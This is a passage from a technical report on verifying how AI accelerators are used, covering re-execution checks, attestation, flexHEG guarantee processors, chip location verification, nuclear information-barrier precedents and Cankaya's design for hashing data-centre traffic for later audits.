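Verde uses this to settle disputes between two providers that have run the same job. A referee with very little computing power compares their hashes to find where they first disagree. Suppose they trained a model for 8,000 steps and each sends 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first interval with a mismatch, and the providers repeat that interval and send a hash for every 20 steps. One more round identifies the exact step. The referee then uses the same procedure to find the first operation in that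 step on which the providers disagree, such as a single matrix product, and computes only that operation. Providers that keep 20 checkpoints per round have to repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

A small trusted chip could act as the referee, while both providers use untrusted accelerators. The referee always accepts the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the scheme only works if the providers are unlikely to collude.

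Arun and colleagues measured how much RepOps slows the computation down, but did not test Verde against deliberate cheating. They report these increases in running time:

| GPU | Model | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, 16 GB | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 218% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama, 1 billion | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama, 8 billion | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The real cost for a modern AI company would be much higher. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, and an A100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is a sixteenth of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Someone also has to pay for the second provider. RepOps can't yet reproduce the training of a large model because it works on only one GPU at a time.

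### Reproducing every rounding step

Cankaya leaves the prover's software unchanged and imitates its rounding. His emulator runs on an ordinary CPU and copies the order in which a particular GPU adds numbers, how many digits it keeps at each stage, and how it approximates functions such as exponentials.

To use this method, the verifier needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the prover divided the model among its GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the prover has to record one extra number each time it runs a batch through the model. The prover can also save a hash of the model's internal values at the end of a text, for the verifier to compare with its own hash.

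Cankaya tested the emulator on a four-billion-parameter model. For one type of layer, it matched every intermediate value on four types of GPU when the GPUs used an openly available library. For the more complicated attention layer, it matched all 71 million values from a 4,000-token text on an A100. It also reproduced full runs of the model on texts of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed on very short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's own library uses an undocumented method, and got 37.9 per cent of the values in one step wrong.

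*Hawkeye* (2026) supports part of this result. Its simulators of GPU matrix units gave exactly the right bits in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. That confirms the basic arithmetic but not the emulation of a whole model.

A verifier can learn more from an exact match than from an approximate one. If an operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the change in batch size may alter the rounding of the declared answers. When Cankaya compared results from different types of GPU directly, differences between the chips hid this effect, so detecting it requires exact emulation or identical hardware. The method isn't reliable on its own, because changing the batch size often makes no difference when the model is reading a long text, and some developers choose software whose results never depend on the batch size.

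Emulation is slow, so the verifier can check only a sample. Repeating 3,200 texts a day would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of its texts. Cankaya estimates that this would take three current server CPUs at normal efficiency, or at least 30 with the emulator's overhead, if each text has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights per token. The overhead is a guess, since he has not optimised the program. His estimate also assumes AMD chips made by TSMC, and a verifier who trusts only 28 nm chips would need many more.

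The emulator doesn't cover training or mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya argues that mixture-of-experts models need no new kinds of arithmetic, but he has not built an emulator for them. Training is harder to emulate because some of its software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and developers increasingly use them because they make faults easier to trace.

### Checking with an accelerator the verifier doesn't trust

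Repeating the work on a modern accelerator would be much faster than using older chips, but the verifier may not trust that accelerator any more than the prover's. In his system overview, Cankaya proposes a blinded arrangement to address this problem. A small trusted chip holds the prover's claimed output. It sends the accelerator the inputs to the computation but not the claimed output, then compares the accelerator's answer with the claim.

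If the accelerator had access to the claimed output, a trojan could make it return that output without doing the computation. Without access, it has practically no chance of matching a long fingerprint of the model's internal values by chance, so the simplest way to match a true claim is to do the computation. The trusted chip only has to store data, pass it on and compare numbers, so a mature-node chip or an FPGA is good enough.

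For the same power, a modern accelerator can repeat about 20 times as much work as 28 nm chips. It would therefore take about 18 days to run the 299 checks for one Nvidia rack that would take the older chips a year.

The arrangement works only if the accelerator has no other way to learn the claim, so it must sit in a sealed environment with no connection to the prover. The trusted chip must also ensure that the inputs, which the prover supplies, don't contain the expected answer in disguised form. It helps if the prover committed to the inputs before it knew which run the verifier would choose. The faster kind of re-execution sends the generated text to the accelerator as input, so the verifier can't use that text as the hidden answer and has to compare internal values instead.

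Blinding doesn't help if both accelerators contain the same trojan and make the same error, which is a limitation of any comparison of two chips. The verifier can reduce this risk by using an accelerator of a different design, but it then needs RepOps, emulation or a tolerance to handle differences in rounding. An untrusted accelerator could also make an honest prover look guilty by returning wrong answers. The verifier can repeat any disputed run on another machine, or settle the dispute with slow emulation on a chip it trusts.

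With these precautions, a verifier can check individual results using leading-edge chips it doesn't trust. This protects the result of the check but not the secrecy of the data, because the chips receive the weights and the users' text. Cankaya describes the design but doesn't report having built it.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Freivalds' test | Zero-knowledge proofs | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
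| Extra work for the prover | Sends the inputs and outputs of every layer | Often 1,000 times the original work or more, for each run it proves | From almost none (DiFR, emulation) to more than double the running time (RepOps) |
| Work for the verifier | Roughly a thousandth of each large matrix product, plus the non-linear steps | Usually seconds per proof, sometimes a minute or more | The full cost of each sampled run |
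| Secrecy | The checker sees the data in every layer | Hides the weights, but usually not the architecture | The weights and user data must enter a guarded machine |
| Trusted hardware | A small chip that can also compute the non-linear steps | Any trusted computer that can check the proof | A trusted processor, or a small trusted chip with a blinded accelerator |
| What a successful check proves | The matrix products are exactly right | A whole-number version of the committed model gives the stated result | The declared model gives the stated result, exactly or within a tolerance |

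For large models as companies run them today, re-executing a random sample of the computation is the most practical choice. It works with floating-point numbers and adds little to the operator's costs, but someone has to guard the machine that repeats the work. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense where the operator refuses to put its weights on any such machine and the verifier needs only a few hundred checks.

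None of these methods rules out the possibility that the accelerators also did other work, so a verifier who needs to rule that out must also monitor the accelerators.

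## Can rivals trust the same chip?

A chip inside or beside an accelerator can monitor it and report what it does. Rivals can use such a report to settle a dispute only if they all trust the chip that produced it. Many data-centre accelerators already contain a circuit that signs reports about the accelerator, but it mainly serves customers who trust the accelerator's designer.

### What an attestation rests on

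Attestation on an accelerator usually involves four steps:

1. The chip gets a private key during manufacture, a secret number that should never leave it. The designer signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. Each time the chip starts, it hashes every piece of firmware before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. A verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements and sends back the result.
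4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with the hashes of the firmware it expects. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption, so that a customer can run a model on a rented accelerator while keeping the data hidden from the machine's owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are extending the idea to records of training. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can then check how the developer trained a model. The developer can still run other software that leaves no records, so the signatures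 only support claims about the work the developer declares.

Every step of attestation depends on the designer and the foundry. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. A designer who kept copies of the keys could sign reports for chips that don't exist. A foundry that altered the measuring circuit could make a chip report approved firmware while running something else. An American verifier who relied on attestation from an Ascend chip would therefore be trusting Huawei and SMIC, while a Chinese verifier using a Rubin's attestation would be trusting Nvidia and TSMC.

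The machine's owner could also tamper with it. Nvidia did not claim in 2025 that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers with physical access have defeated commercial versions of such protections. Petrie and Aarne think software backed by attestation may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break it. For agreements between states, they see it as a stopgap that needs support from seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

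### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose fitting accelerators with a monitoring system that rival states could all accept. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. The main parts of the system, called flexHEG, are a guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator and checks claims about its use, and an enclosure, which protects both chips from tampering. The designs would be open, and all parties would monitor the supply chain.

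Suppose a developer wants to prove that it used less than an agreed amount of computing to train a model. The guarantee processor beside each accelerator counts the operations and sends the encrypted count to the other guarantee processors. They add up the counts, and one of them signs a statement that the total is below the limit. The verifier doesn't learn the exact total or anything else about the model.

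The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size unless the developer includes agreed safety tests. Under the proposal, the power to change these rules could be given to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. To keep security fixes current, the processor might stop its accelerator unless it receives an approved update about every three months. This would give the approvers a lot of power. If updates needed the consent of three out of five states, any three could shut down everyone's accelerators within months by refusing. The proposal includes an option to allow some workloads irrevocably, which would limit this power.

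A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. This is enough to check claims about past use if the owner is a covert adversary. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, erases the keys and can permanently disable the accelerator. Limits on future use require this second kind, because an owner who has decided to abandon an agreement no longer cares whether an inspector discovers the tampering.

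Security modules for banks and governments already use tamper-responsive enclosures. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

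That cost matters because a cheat would need to open many enclosures. If a state tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 accelerators, an inspector who examined 29 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided tampering always leaves visible traces. An imperfect seal may be good enough against a covert adversary, unless opening one enclosure would reveal a valuable secret.

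Accelerators are also much harder to enclose than a bank's security module because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, or the enclosure has to fit between the chip and its cooler. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but technicians would have to break the seal to make repairs. If each accelerator had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97.5 per cent chance of at least one failure. The operator would have to install spares before sealing the rack and leave failed chips in place.

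### Which parts need a new accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such monitoring to accelerators:

| Option | Where the monitoring runs | What the accelerator's maker must do | Role for a mature-node foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | A new block on the accelerator's die, or a chip on its board | Redesign the accelerator | Can make the new part only if it is a separate chip |
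| Retrofitted hardware | A plug-in card or a replacement network card | Little, unless the card needs new access to memory | Can make the new chip |
| Firmware | Small processors already on the accelerator | Write or approve the firmware, and sign it | None |
| Software | The CPUs that manage the accelerators | Support attestation | None |

Integrated hardware would be the most secure but would take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older accelerators would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the proposal appeared, monitored chips would have replaced the others sometime between late 2028 and early 2033. The proposal's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

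Firmware is quicker, and the processors it would run on can already monitor most of what the accelerator does. But firmware leaves the designer and the foundry in the trusted computing base, and an outsider would struggle to confirm that a proprietary chip runs the firmware as intended.

A retrofit offers the best chance of basing trust on a chip made in an older factory. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing cores on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. One 192nd of a Rubin chip's peak rate would be 91 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's 28 nm TPU has a peak rate just above that and uses about 3 per cent of Rubin's share of a site's power. On paper, a chip from an older factory could therefore just about repeat this work, although it would need better memory than the TPU and would have to reproduce Rubin's floating-point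 arithmetic.

The guarantee processor's access to data matters more. Petrie and Aarne favour placing the processor on the only path into and out of the accelerator, in a component they call an interlock. It can then treat the accelerator as a black box, much as TrustGuard's Sentry does with a processor. The interlock would also encrypt the data that leaves the enclosure, so it has to keep up with the link's data rate.

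A circuit that encrypts 16 bytes per clock tick at 500 MHz handles 8 GB/s. A fast network card carries 100 GB/s and would need 13 of these circuits, which looks manageable on a mature node. The direct links between Nvidia's H100 GPUs carry 900 GB/s and would need 113 circuits. The H100's memory traffic, about 3,000 GB/s, would need 375, and newer accelerators move several times as much.

The network card is therefore the most realistic place for a retrofit. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's network cards with its own in some racks. However, a card that connects racks doesn't see the traffic between the 72 GPUs within each rack. It might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, but in 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing blocked third-party devices from doing this, so the two would have to be made compatible.

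Existing hardware is more modest. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. An owner can't easily falsify the measurements without physical changes, and they can help distinguish types of workload, though they are unlikely to identify a particular model. By late 2026 developers had also tested or released components that could support a larger system, including location software and ways to recognise individual GPUs. None of these puts an openly designed processor in the accelerator's data path inside an enclosure that responds to tampering.

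### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal that returns after *t* milliseconds has been at most 100 × *t* km away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. If a server in Kuala Lumpur received the reply within 10 ms, the chip would have to be within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

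An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Busy networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign its reply also add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip could be. A verifier therefore needs servers close to where it expects chips to be.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how much this matters. They rented GPUs and timed signals between them and computers around the world:

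| Machine | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

The B200 did better because one of the computers was near enough to get a reply in 0.79 ms. In an earlier test with fewer servers, the closest reply only narrowed the location of a machine supposedly in Sofia to a radius of 3,168 km, so the researchers could not rule out Reykjavik.

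The delay shows where the reply came from, but the verifier has to rely on the signature to know that the right chip sent it. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access may be able to extract the key, which would let another device impersonate the chip. They propose identifying the GPU by small physical differences that arise during manufacture, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in recognising the same GPU in small-scale tests.

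Alpay and Alpay also built a way to fingerprint a GPU without a stored key. Their program measures how long each core takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. On one RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the timings typically varied by only 0.025 per cent. The pattern also reveals the type of chip. A V100 behaves as a single unit, while the cores of a B200 split into two groups of 74, one on each die. Reaching the other die's memory takes 30 clock cycles longer. A cloud company would therefore have trouble passing off one model as another.

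Alpay and Alpay's headline result is weaker than it sounds because the two GPUs tested were different products, with 170 and 188 cores. The program matched all 358 cores to the correct GPU, but a smuggler would swap one unit for another of the *same* model. For that case, they rely on earlier research. Six hours is also short compared with the years a chip spends in a data centre.

Fingerprints also need a very low error rate if a verifier has to recognise every chip in a large register. A method that made no mistakes in 299 trials could still have an error rate of 1 per cent, or 10,000 mistakes among a million chips.

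The method also doesn't firmly link the fingerprint to the location. Alpay and Alpay argue that a stand-in near the server would fail the check because it couldn't reproduce the registered chip's timings. But a full scan of the B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, while the location check depends on a reply in under a millisecond, so the quick reply doesn't show which chip produced the scan. They say the method suits cooperative hosts, which makes it useful to a customer checking a cloud company's claims but much weaker against a state that controls the whole machine.

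### The Chip Security Act and the fear of back doors

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The original bill required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

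The committee's version is looser. Rehman, who notes that she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms. One is periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the law might not lead to any location checks by signal delay. She rightly objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give the owner time to move things.

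The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by November 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed in early December to put the act in the final text. Eastland writes that the text now calls for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Congress still had to pass the defence bill for the act to become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

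An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told a sponsor of the bill that the requirements were technically doable. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for US government audits.

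Chinese officials have treated such features as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches. Chinese buyers can't verify the denial because they have neither the chip's design nor a way to inspect a whole accelerator. American buyers of Huawei's chips would have the same problem.

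Petrie and colleagues expect demand for early versions of flexHEG to come from companies that want to protect their models and from American export controls. If the first guarantee processors are introduced to enforce those controls, China will have more reason to suspect later ones, even if their designs are open.

### Thirty years of nuclear inspection equipment

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem since the late 1980s. A treaty might require a country to dismantle a set number of nuclear warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that the objects being dismantled are real warheads. A warhead's radiation can show this, but it also reveals how the warhead works. Researchers therefore proposed information barriers, which are devices that measure the radiation and display only whether the object passes.

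In a warhead inspection, the host country has to be sure that the measuring device doesn't leak its measurements, and the inspectors have to be sure that it has no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. A chip that checks AI workloads would also have to satisfy both sides, but it would be protecting model weights instead of a warhead's design.

*CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) introduced one of the earliest such systems, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Brookhaven built a prototype in the early 1990s around an Intel 80186 processor, on a circuit board whose parts and connections were easy to see. The prototype had no operating system, and all its memory was on four removable cards. One card held the program, and the inspecting party supplied another with a check value for every word of the program. If a word didn't match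 its check value, the machine stopped, so the host couldn't change the program on its own.

*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how the parties could check the chips. They would choose one for the device and others at random from a large stock, then take the others apart to look for extra logic or memory. The paper presents this as a possible procedure and reports no results from it. A Russian team studying CIVET at the time liked that it was more open than two other American prototypes, which used commercial instruments with undocumented components. But the team listed the search for unintended circuits in the computer as a possible weak point that needed more work.

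Sandia National Laboratories put more emphasis on the enclosure. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes two devices that Sandia developed from 1999 onwards. Each used one processor for the secret measurements and a separate one to communicate with the operator. Sandia welded TRIS into a steel case that inspectors could scan electrically for damage. In tests on a similar container, the scans revealed repaired drill holes as small as a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm). Inspectors could also compare a hash of the firmware with the hash from an identical device they knew to be correct.

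TRIS's radiation analyser sat outside the protected case, and the firmware check didn't cover one of its programmable chips. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes a successor that fixed both problems. It also used a thermal camera to check the case within seconds, although this check missed the smallest of the repaired holes. After about a decade of work, the new device was running in the laboratory, but its power supply still needed remanufacturing.

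By then, Britain and Norway had started a joint project that built two prototypes. The two countries published the schematics and software of a device based on a simple 8-bit microcontroller. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed this and the earlier systems and concluded that none was widely accepted. No device had satisfied both the host, who had to allow it near secret objects, and the inspector, who had to believe its results. Kütt and Glaser blamed a lack of trust in the electronics.

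### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser, at Princeton, tried to solve the problem with a much older processor. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer that uses the MOS 6502. The 6502 design dates from the 1970s, and the one in the prototype was made in the early 1980s. It has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz.

There are three arguments for trusting the 6502 processor. It is so small and slow that a hidden function would have little room and little computing power. It also predates the application, so a saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plan an attack on a treaty device that nobody had thought of. Finally, enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so a suspicious party can compare a chip with a well-understood design.

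The device records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the number in each group, M, with the number in a reference measurement, T, and adds up

(M − T)² / T

over all the groups. If the reference has 10,000 counts in a group and the new measurement has 10,300, that group adds 9 to the total. An object passes if the total is below an agreed limit. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the researchers made 450 of them. The results were practically the same as those of a modern detector.

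Kütt and Glaser tested the device with ordinary laboratory radiation sources and a mock-up, not a warhead, and no government has had to accept it. The argument from age also doesn't cover the two new circuit cards they designed for it, which use a commercial power module and a separate chip to digitise the signal. They published the schematics, but both sides would still have to authenticate those parts.

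| System | Main processor | What its developers had shown | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 80186 | A working prototype | Russian experts were still evaluating it in 2001 |
| TRIS | Two PC processors | A working device in a tamper-indicating case | Not widely accepted; successor in the laboratory in 2010 |
| UK–Norway | 8-bit microcontroller | Two prototypes, with published designs | Not widely accepted |
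| Apple IIe device | MOS 6502 | 450 laboratory measurements | Proof of concept only |

A 6502 is too slow to monitor an AI data centre. Even if each chip hashed one byte per clock tick, far faster than it really can, a single 100 GB/s link would need 100,000 of them. A weaker version of the argument from age might still support using mature-node chips made before 2020, when hardly anyone was planning AI treaties. But their makers knew that customers would put them in sensitive equipment, and the verifier would need proof that the chips were really that old.

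### The dispute over jointly trusted chips

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. They propose building trust by publishing the design and letting all parties watch production. Petrie and Aarne add several defences against back doors. Inspectors could compare randomly chosen chips with the design, the guarantee logic could run on FPGAs, or each accelerator could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on every decision.

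Cankaya recommends that the field give much lower priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He argues that nobody can easily prove a chip contains no trojan, particularly since a foundry can alter a circuit's behaviour through doping alone. The same problem affects the parts around the chip. A device that reads an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and even one country's security agencies need years and costly infrastructure to secure their own supply of such processors. He proposes using separately trusted chips instead, linked by simple optical parts that contain no logic and that both sides can inspect.

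He also cites arms control, where, in his reading, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

The record does support him on complexity. The processors in these devices were already simple by the standards of their time, and they did little more than count and compare. A guarantee processor that encrypts network traffic, accepts updates and repeats part of an accelerator's work would be far more complicated. If it enforces rules, it would also have more power over its host, because it could switch off the host's accelerators, whereas an information barrier can't switch off a country's warheads.

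But the lack of acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. Sandia developed TRADS for START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded, so neither side had to decide in a negotiation whether the device was good enough. There is also no record of a real test of what the proponents suggest. The British and Norwegian team published its schematics but used a commercial microcontroller, and a board schematic doesn't show what is inside the chip. CIVET's developers described random sampling and destructive inspection without reporting that anyone had carried them out.

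Inspectors can now use electron microscopes to compare small chips made at 28 nm and above with their layout files, which makes a version of CIVET's procedure practical. Suppose two rivals order 10,000 copies of an open, fixed-function chip from a mature-node foundry. Each takes apart its own random sample of 294. If a rival finds no alterations in its sample, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the chips have a detectable one. Neither has to rely on the other's laboratory, and 9,412 chips are left to use.

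Up to about 90 of the remaining chips could still be altered, and how much that matters depends on what the chips do. If they only hash records, a few altered chips leave small gaps that other checks may cover, but a single altered guarantee processor with access to a developer's weights might leak them. Changes to doping are still hard to find, and open designs usually leave out the memory and analogue blocks.

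It therefore seems possible that rivals could both trust a small chip with a fixed function, although nobody has shown that two rival states would accept one. They seem much less likely to both trust a programmable guarantee processor. Cankaya's conclusion seems right for a complete accelerator, because nobody can inspect one.

If three manufacturers supply the guarantee processors and the system compares their outputs, rivals don't all have to trust the same processor, so the two sides' remaining disagreement is about enforcement. When two rivals' chips only *check* a claim, a mismatch leads to an investigation and the accelerators keep running. When the chips control whether an accelerator may run, the designers have to decide what happens after a mismatch. Requiring both chips to agree lets either rival stop the other's work, while using a third chip to break the tie means both rivals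 have to trust whoever made it. Separately trusted chips are therefore much better suited to verification than to automatic limits on use.

Cankaya's approach also relies less on the enclosure. He doubts that any seal will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so he assumes there will be cameras, sensors and, if necessary, guards from both sides. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

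This works only at sites that the verifier knows about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, objected that rivals would at least need chip tracking that both trust, because a government could otherwise build a secret data centre with the help of its own companies. Cankaya agreed that the problem is very important but left it out of his design because he considered its solutions more political than technical. Location checks and fingerprints don't solve it, because nobody will ask an unregistered chip to identify itself.

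## Monitoring accelerators from outside with simple hardware

A hidden computation is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out of the building. A verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the accelerators. It can enclose a group of them so that all their traffic passes through a few known cables, and record everything that crosses the boundary. Later, it picks random parts of the record and asks the operator to explain them. TrustGuard's Sentry applies a similar idea to a single processor, but it has to check each output before releasing it. The recording equipment at a data centre's boundary mainly has to compute hashes, because most of the checking can be done later.

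Cankaya describes such a scheme in his system overview, where he also rejects jointly trusted chips. The overview is a working draft, and he asks readers to point out its mistakes. He wants states to be able to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months. The hardest case he considers is an operator using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A count of the site's total operations would not reveal this, so he wants a record detailed enough to identify every pass through a model.

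The record covers only the accelerators inside the boundary, so finding undeclared data centres still depends on tracking chips. Strict monitoring could even give operators a reason to move sensitive work to undeclared sites.

### One request, from the cable to the audit room

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's design, the request and the answer go through these steps:

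1. The request reaches a group of a few hundred accelerators over a monitored cable. An optical splitter on the cable sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a device that records traffic without interrupting it.
2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group. It has a fixed circuit and runs no software. It never interprets the packets' contents, so it can't tell a contract from a software update.
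3. The hashes go to the verifier as commitments, and the operator gets a copy. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap doesn't add a timestamp, because the last digits could carry a hidden message.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. It stores the traffic on site and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
5. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to an isolated audit room at the site. The operator has to supply the traffic behind them, the model's weights and details such as the batch size.
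6. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the contract and the summary, and re-execute the model. They then check whether the rules allow this model and this use.
7. The room releases a short message in an agreed format. If there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it might point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

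The tap hashes both the request and the answer, because they cross the same cable. It cuts the stream at arbitrary points, so without a manifest the verifier would have to request long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting complete files. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the audit room can check it.

An audit can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, the audit fails outright. If re-execution gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the computation, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the room disagree, they release no verdict and an investigation begins.

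Because the tap only records, the verifier can change what it looks for without replacing any hardware. It can also search old records with newer software, so a cheater risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet. This flexibility matters most for judging how people use a model, which is harder than checking whether the model is on an approved list. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors. In one protocol he cites, the inspector reads private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which reveals at most two bits per question. It is not yet known how well such inspectors resist text written to mislead them.

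### How the two sides check each other's chips

The verifier relies on the tap, so it would supply the tap itself. The operator then has a device it doesn't trust reading its customers' data. To check that the device sends out only hashes, the operator puts a splitter on the device's output fibre. Both sides then see the same bits, and the operator can compare each hash with one it computes itself.

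Light can also carry information outside the bits, such as in small timing changes or an extra wavelength. The operator therefore passes the tap's signal through its own gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and then back into new light. The gateway can also send the hashes in batches or at random times. Because the gateway could change the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

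The audit room needs more complicated equipment because it has to run models and inspection software. Cankaya proposes at least three separate groups of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters send every group the same inputs, and each group computes its own verdict. A message leaves the room only if all the verdicts agree, so a trojan in one group can block a message but can't forge one. For the heavy computation, each group can use an untrusted accelerator in the blinded arrangement.

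With these comparisons, the two sides don't need a chip that they both trust. Each needs a source of chips that it trusts, but doesn't have to persuade its rival to trust them. As with any comparison of chips, the groups must not share a component that could make them all fail in the same way.

### The parts that both sides inspect

Both sides still have to trust the parts that decide which device receives which signal. Cankaya limits these to optical and mechanical parts that contain no logic:

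| Part | What it does | What an inspector has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Sends the same light to two or more devices | In the simplest type, that it is only fused glass fibre |
| One-way link | Lets data in without letting any out | That nothing at the receiving end can emit light, and that no signal travels backwards |
| Enclosure | Keeps signals from bypassing the taps | That there are no extra cables or gaps, and that filters and shielding work |

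None of these parts requires a leading-edge fab. Glass splitters have no transistors. Lasers and light detectors are semiconductor devices, but they don't need the newest lithography. An inspector can examine a fused splitter under a microscope. If that isn't enough, designers can make the parts quick to replace so that a laboratory can take random ones apart.

The enclosure is the hardest of the three. Standards exist for rooms that protect government secrets, but the filters and shielding that meet them are expensive and often partly handmade. Cankaya wants a cheaper enclosure that factories can mass-produce. He would combine shielding and power-line filters with deliberate radio noise, and install sensors that raise an alarm if servers emit suspicious signals. Cameras or guards would monitor who enters the site and what they touch.

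He thinks keeping hidden signals below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kbit/s, sending out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years, but sending an uncompressed 1,000-token answer would take only about 17 seconds.

### A gateway for a whole data centre

Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device for the boundary of a whole data centre. It sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, so it can hash readable data. If the internal network encrypts the traffic again, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator has to store the keys for later audits.

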